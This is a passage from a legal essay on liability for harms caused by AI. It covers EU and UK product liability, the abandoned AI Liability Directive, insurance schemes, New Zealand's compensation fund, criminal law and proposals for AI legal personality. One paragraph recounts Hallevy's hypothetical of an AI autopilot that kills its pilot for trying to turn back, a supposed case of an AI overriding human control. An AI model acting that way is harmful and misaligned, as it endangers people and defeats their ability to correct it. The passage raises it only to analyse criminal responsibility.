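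The pedestrian hit by the January robot can also sue the developer, as the maker of a defective component. If both companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. Neither company can use the shortcut's late appearance as a defence if the manufacturer can still update the robot. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over route data that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume a defect. She could still lose if the robot was moving slowly with good brakes and she stepped straight in front of it, because the public cannot expect a robot to avoid every collision. If the robot was defective but she was partly at fault, the court could reduce her damages.

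The shop is a user in both cases, and neither Directive makes users liable unless they also act as a producer, for instance by selling the robot under their own name. Under the 2024 Directive, the shop could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot outside the original manufacturer's control and put it back into service.

The November robot might come under the new rules. Under the recitals, a product that has changed substantially through continuous learning counts as newly put into service when the change happens. A lawyer could argue that a robot that changed this much in 2028 became a new product that year. The argument is untested and would require a bigger change than one new route.

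### An AI adviser that loses money

Suppose a customer asks an AI adviser where to invest €40,000 and loses all of it in unsuitable bonds. The adviser is software, and so a product under the 2024 Directive, but she has no claim under it because nobody was injured and none of her property or data was damaged. The Directive expressly excludes privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from physical or other covered damage. She would have no claim under the 1985 Directive either.

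If the adviser had told her that a poisonous mushroom was safe to eat, her injury would count, but the argument about books would arise again. The 2024 Directive treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. It does not settle how to treat an AI system's answer, which is information produced by software. A court could say that she is complaining about the answer, as the readers did in *Winter*, or that software which gives lethal answers is itself unsafe. The second view seems better, because the system generated the answer when she asked, and its developer could have tested how it handled questions about mushrooms.

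### The fault-based law the EU abandoned

The investor would need a contract claim or a fault-based claim under national law. For a while the EU planned to make fault-based claims easier too. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission found that national laws gave victims of new technology at least basic protection, but that AI's complexity, opacity and capacity to change could make compensation hard to obtain. It recommended strict liability for those who operate technology that carries an increased risk of harm to others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. That rule might have made the shop liable, which product liability does not. The group also thought producers should lose the defence for undiscoverable defects where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur.

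The European Parliament took up the idea of operator liability in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a draft. Operators of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable, even if they had been careful or the AI had acted autonomously, and would have had to carry insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain serious non-material harm that led to economic loss. Operators of other AI would have been liable unless they could show that they had taken due care.

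The Commission chose something much weaker. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept liability based on fault and dealt only with proof:

- **Article 3** would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.
- **Article 4** would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did or failed to do. The claimant would first have had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and prove that the output caused the damage.

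The proposal would have helped the investor only a little. Investment advice is not on the list of high-risk uses in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 safety law for AI, so she could not have used article 3. Article 4 would have helped her only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Even then she would have needed to find someone at fault, so it would have changed nothing in Turner's harder case, where everybody was careful.

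In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and the withdrawal followed later that year. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that a further law would burden companies before anyone knew whether it was needed. Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for the proposal in Parliament, objected that withdrawal would create legal uncertainty and benefit only large technology companies. His objection is strongest for the losses that the 2024 Directive does not cover. A person who loses money because of an AI system, or is unfairly refused a job by one, still depends on national rules on fault and proof, which differ across the 27 member states, or on separate laws such as those against discrimination.

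### Software under Britain's 1987 Act

Great Britain is not adopting the 2024 Directive. It still uses the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which Parliament passed to comply with the 1985 Directive and which covers "goods" and electricity. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that strict liability typically applies only where AI is part of a tangible product. Whittaker reports that pure software is unlikely to count as goods. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law*, on the draft Statement, gives a CD-ROM as an example of a tangible product. Strict liability for the same faulty program could therefore depend on whether a customer buys it on a disc or downloads it, apparently only because the Act is old.

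The delivery robot is tangible, so an English pedestrian can sue its manufacturer under the 1987 Act. Her claim against the separate software developer is much less certain. Northern Ireland will adopt the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A pedestrian there could then have a strict liability claim against the developer that an English pedestrian might not have.

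The taskforce concluded that English law can already deal with AI harms through contract, negligence and product liability, without a special regime, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). But the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI, in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). The two positions are compatible, since a claimant who cannot use the Act may still be able to sue in negligence, though she would have to prove fault.

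The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* lists provisional proposals that would bring British law close to the EU's. Software and AI systems would count as products however the customer receives them, and compensation would extend to lost data and to property with mixed private and professional uses. Claimants who face exceptional difficulty proving their case could rely on a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism". One proposal goes beyond the EU's wording by expressly covering the design features of social media and other online platforms. The existing defences would stay, with changes to make them work for digital products, so British courts too would have to decide when a defect in a learning system was undiscoverable. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.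 Any change would then need legislation.

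## Can contract, insurance, compensation funds, criminal law or legal personality fill the gap?

The investor who lost €40,000 by following an AI adviser has no product liability claim, but she probably has a contract with the company that runs the adviser. If the company promised her suitable investments, she can sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. The pedestrian hit by the delivery robot has no such promise to rely on.

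### Promises made in advance

A contract lets people decide before an accident who will pay for it, and a company can agree to pay even for harm it could not have prevented. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept all liability when its cars were in autonomous mode. Turner cites this promise alongside *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1892). The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and sued. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the advertisement was an offer to the whole world, which she had accepted by using the smoke ball.

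A Volvo buyer could argue that the chief executive made a similar offer. The argument would be weaker than Carlill's, since a court might treat a remark about future cars as a statement of policy rather than an offer. A pedestrian would struggle even more, because she did nothing in return for the promise. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a contract term meant for their benefit. The shop and the robot's manufacturer could give injured pedestrians that right in their contract, but they have little reason to do so. They are more likely to agree which of them will bear the £40,000 if she wins, and that agreement would not affect her claim.

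People who do have a contract often don't know what it says. In *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), which Turner cites, a man left a bag at a station cloakroom and got a ticket limiting the railway's liability to £10. The court held that he could be bound by terms he had not read if the railway had given him reasonable notice of them. EU law now makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers, and a British business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. These rules stop a company from contracting out of liability it already has, but they don't create liability where everybody was careful.

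Contracts that AI systems make for their users cause surprisingly little trouble. Turner quotes UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, as saying that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for its messages. The commission left this principle out of the formal text of its convention on electronic contracts. Under the principle, a shop whose AI ordered 500 robots instead of five would be bound by the order, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake.

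### Insurance that pays first

Insurance works for strangers as well as customers. Turner discusses a scheme that Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer who later became a judge, proposed in 1996 for networks of interacting AI programs. Karnow expected that nobody would be able to trace a loss on such a network to one program, let alone to one person's mistake. He proposed a registry to which developers would submit their AI agents:

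1. The registry would test the agent and set a premium according to its risk.
2. It would certify the agent by inserting a unique encrypted warranty, so that others could check the certificate and refuse to deal with agents that lacked one.
3. If a certified agent was involved in a loss, the registry would pay without an inquiry into fault.

Karnow thought more intelligent agents would carry more risk and should cost more to insure. Turner doubts this, since some AI does harm because it is not intelligent enough to recognise the consequences of its actions. He thinks the risk depends more on how much responsibility people give a system.

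The registry would also have to set a price for an agent that keeps learning after its test, without knowing what it will learn. An insurer that covered thousands of similar robots could adjust premiums as accidents happened, but it would have no such record for a new kind of AI or for a rare catastrophe. Insurers can also exclude risks they dislike, as many do with terrorism, or leave a market, so requiring owners to buy insurance does not guarantee that anyone will sell it.

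The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 builds on compulsory motor insurance. When an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove fault or a defect. The insurer can then bring a contribution claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the victim. Turner objects that the difficult issues of responsibility are "not solved, just kicked down the road".

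The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving, which a shop's delivery robot would probably not be. If Parliament passed the same rule for delivery robots, the shop's insurer would pay the pedestrian £40,000, or £30,000 if she was a quarter to blame for stepping in front of the robot. The insurer could then claim against the software developer, but it would have to prove carelessness or a defect, as the pedestrian would otherwise have had to do. If it succeeded, the developer would bear the loss. If everybody had been careful and the robot was not defective, the insurer would bear it. A £40,000 loss spread over 10,000 insured robots is £4 per robot.

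Turner's criticism is therefore right about the insurer, but it is too harsh about the victim, because the scheme closes the gap for her. Companies that can afford lawyers and experts still argue about foreseeability and defects, and if they never resolve the argument, people who use robots bear the cost. The scheme puts somewhat less pressure on developers, because an insurer may decide that a £40,000 claim is not worth litigating.

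The Act's insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but the government had not recognised any vehicles under them when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The 2024 Act keeps the rule that the insurer pays first and replaces the government's list with a system for authorising vehicles. Ministers planned to have the new system fully working in the second half of 2027.

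### A fund instead of a lawsuit

New Zealand has gone further and replaced injury lawsuits with its Accident Compensation scheme, which since 1974 has covered almost everyone injured by accident in the country, whoever was to blame. The scheme pays for treatment and generally replaces 80% of lost earnings, using general taxation and levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners. In exchange, victims give up the right to sue for compensation, although courts can still award exemplary damages to punish outrageous conduct.

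If the robot had hit the pedestrian in Auckland, she would have filed a claim form without anyone needing to know why the robot chose the car park. She might have received less than £40,000, since the scheme does not pay ordinary damages for pain and suffering. The investor would have received nothing, because the scheme covers injuries, not financial losses.

A compensation fund might weaken deterrence, because a developer that never pays for a particular accident has less reason to prevent it, and a flat levy charges careful and careless firms alike. But the evidence that lawsuits deter anyone is weaker than lawyers tend to assume. Turner cites Donald Harris, who wanted to replace injury claims with a no-fault scheme and admitted that the link between damages and deterrence was unproven. He also cites Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where more parents collected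 their children late after the centres began fining them for it, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Developers might come to see a levy the same way. A fund could reduce the problem by charging more to firms whose systems cause more injuries, but it would then have to work out which system caused each injury, which would bring back some of the old disputes.

The other worry is that a scheme that works in New Zealand, which had fewer than five million people when Turner wrote, might not work for a country of 70 million or for software that one company sells in a hundred countries at once. A government could start with a narrower scheme. Turner's example is Germany's workplace accident insurance, which all employers pay for and which frees them from ordinary liability to their injured staff unless they acted wilfully. A fund for injuries caused by AI could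 work in much the same way, with developers paying in, though it would need a definition of AI to determine which victims could claim.

### Crimes without a criminal

If the pedestrian had died, money might not have satisfied the family, and they might have wanted somebody to go to prison. Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or a conscious decision to risk it. The robot performed the act but has no mind that criminal law recognises, and the people behind it may not have intended or expected the death.

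Turner organises his analysis around the work of law professor Gabriel Hallevy, who described two ways to convict a human. The first treats the AI as an innocent agent. A programmer who makes a factory robot burn the building down at night is guilty of arson, just as an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft. This is easy to apply because the human supplied the intention and used the machine as a tool.

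Hallevy's second way covers harm that was a natural and probable consequence of what a person did. In his example, an AI autopilot has instructions to protect its mission. The human pilot tries to turn back, and the system treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. Nobody intended his death, but the programmer could be guilty of a negligence offence if a reasonable programmer would have foreseen the danger. If the programmer meant the AI to commit one crime and it committed another, Hallevy would go further and convict the programmer of both.

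English law is more reluctant to impose criminal liability. In *R v Jogee* (2016), which Turner cites, the Supreme Court held that someone who joins in one crime is not guilty of a second merely because he foresaw that his partner might commit it. He must have intended to assist or encourage it. Negligence can support a manslaughter conviction, but only if it was gross and there was a serious and obvious risk of death. A shop that failed to check its robot's routes for three weeks might lose a civil claim for conduct that falls well short of a crime.

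Both of Hallevy's ways depend on a blameworthy human. Where no human is to blame, the philosopher John Danaher sees a "retribution gap", which Turner also discusses. When something causes serious harm, people look for an agent to blame and want to see it suffer. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm, but a robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers may not deserve it either. Danaher fears that people will lose faith in the law or find a scapegoat, perhaps the junior employee nearest the machine.

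Psychological research gives some support to the first half of this. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not credit them with mental states and doubted that the punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence. But the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld replied to Danaher that a desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when there is nobody to blame, and that people should learn to control the desire. This seems right, and it makes the retribution gap different from the liability gap. An injured pedestrian without compensation has lost something that the law could restore, whereas a failure to punish may be the correct result if nobody did wrong.

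Turner discusses the Random Darknet Shopper when considering whether a court could convict an AI. A group of artists in Switzerland gave this program a weekly budget of $100 in Bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market, and its purchases included ecstasy tablets. The Swiss authorities seized the program and its purchases, then released the program and charged nobody. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, reviews the usual purposes of punishment and finds that convicting an AI would add little. A fine would deter an AI only if somebody had programmed it to avoid losing money. Regulators can already recall a dangerous product, and engineers can correct a system without a criminal court.

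### Making the AI a legal person

Turner suggests that legal personality could be an "elegant solution" to the difficulty of assigning responsibility for AI. The pedestrian would sue the robot, which could pay her if it owned money. He stresses that this does not mean treating AI as human, because legal personality is a bundle of rights and obligations, and lawmakers can choose what to put in it. A company, for example, can own land and make contracts but cannot vote or marry. He adds that a good scheme would let AI systems hold assets and give each one a verifiable identity or an entry on a register.

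Both features matter in practice. A victim gains nothing by suing a robot with no money, so the law would have to require a minimum fund or insurance. Turner's notes refer to Basel III, the international rules that make banks hold capital against losses. Registration would let the pedestrian identify which AI to sue, but it is hard to define what counts as one AI. One program may run in thousands of robots, each of which learns different habits, and an update could replace most of the program overnight. Somebody would have to decide whether the legal person was the program, the copy or the machine.

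Turner also considers whether legal personality would encourage innovation, as it did for companies. The Future of Life Institute explains that investors once could lose everything they owned if a business failed, so they rarely invested without a large say in how it was run. Limited liability capped their losses at the sum they put in. A developer might likewise build a useful but unpredictable AI if it knew victims could claim only against the AI's own fund.

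Critics of legal personality for AI see the main danger as people hiding behind AI persons to avoid paying for harm. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that this would happen. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, summarises their fear as AI robots becoming "mere liability shields for humans". In his notes, Turner mentions this objection alongside the collapse of the International Tin Council, a body of governments that bought tin to keep up its price. The council ran out of money in 1985 owing huge sums, and the House of Lords held that its member states did not have to pay its creditors because it was a separate legal person.

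Courts can sometimes look behind a company to the people who control it. Turner cites the leading English case, *Petrodel v Prest* (2013), in which the Supreme Court limited this power to situations where people use a company to evade an obligation they already have. A developer that gave its robot a fund of £5,000 before any accident would not be doing that, so the pedestrian would still be £35,000 short. Turner's own proposal, adequate assets from the start, would protect victims better, but its value depends on the amount lawmakers set.

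Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could create AI persons but thinks they should not. He considers the supposed gaps "often overstated" and points out that a new legal person would take on responsibility that the law now places on humans and companies, which would probably benefit producers and users. He also rejects the comparison with companies, because companies consist of humans and are run by them, whereas AI systems are only made by humans. He adds that if an AI person could pay damages only from a central fund, the arrangement would resemble compulsory insurance and the AI's legal personality would be a formality.

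This last point is the hardest for Turner to answer, because the money compensates the pedestrian and a legislature can require it without creating a legal person. Pagallo finds a precedent in the Roman law of slavery. A master could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to trade with, and people who dealt with the slave could claim payment from it. Legal personality also doesn't settle when a robot has been careless. Lawmakers could avoid that question by making the robot strictly liable, but they could just as easily make the shop strictly liable.

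Unlike a fund alone, legal personality could give an AI duties of its own, so that it could commit a wrong. This would remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability. In *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, an Oxford thesis, Rivers (2026) argues for giving autonomous weapons a legal duty not to attack civilians, because they act as "quasi-employees of a military enterprise". On this model, the AI would not need assets of its own, since the organisation behind it would pay. Contrary to the shield objection, personality would then make it easier to hold the organisation liable, although Parliament could achieve this more directly by making businesses vicariously liable for their machines.

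Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, still thinks that states should not create AI persons for now, even though AI has improved. He would instead make AI decisions traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm, but he accepts that superintelligent AI might eventually force lawyers to reconsider. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, is more absolute. She holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human, and that giving responsibility to something people can manufacture and copy would only increase the power of those with capital.

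Others defend a limited legal status for AI. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers the objection that AI lacks consciousness by noting that companies, trusts and states have legal personality without being conscious. Turner's account of legal personality as a useful fiction leads to the same answer. This answers the objection that AI is the wrong kind of thing to be a legal person, but not Chesterman's objection, which is about who would end up paying.

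### What became of "electronic persons"

Legal personality for AI came closest to official support in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots "in the long run". Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Turner wrote that Parliament had proposed legal personality for AI. This slightly overstates what happened, because Parliament only asked the Commission to explore the option, in a non-binding resolution.

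The reaction was still hostile. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter to the Commission in 2018, and Gizmodo reported that more than 150 experts from 14 countries had signed it. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), the signatories rejected the assumption that humans could not be held liable for self-learning robots. They also argued that no existing model of personality fitted, because robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights, and companies and trusts both need humans to run them. Turner's point that lawmakers can choose which rights and duties personality carries answers the worry about human rights, and Chesterman, who does not favour AI personality, makes the same criticism of the letter. That point does not answer the claim that humans are already liable.

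Pagallo notes that the Commission's April 2018 plan for AI did not mention electronic persons. Later EU proposals also left them out. Parliament itself changed course in October 2020, when it called for strict liability and compulsory insurance and said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

In a 2025 discussion paper, Britain's Law Commission said that AI systems can "neither be sued or prosecuted" (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). The UKJT Statement took the same view of current law a year later. The commission doubted that any AI was advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, it expected people to consider the option more often if the technology kept progressing quickly.

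Turner predicted a "domino effect" if even one country recognised AI persons. If Singapore, Malta or the British Virgin Islands did so, others would follow to avoid losing business, and EU states must already recognise companies registered in other member states. So far, most legislation has rejected the idea. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that forbid treating AI as a legal person.
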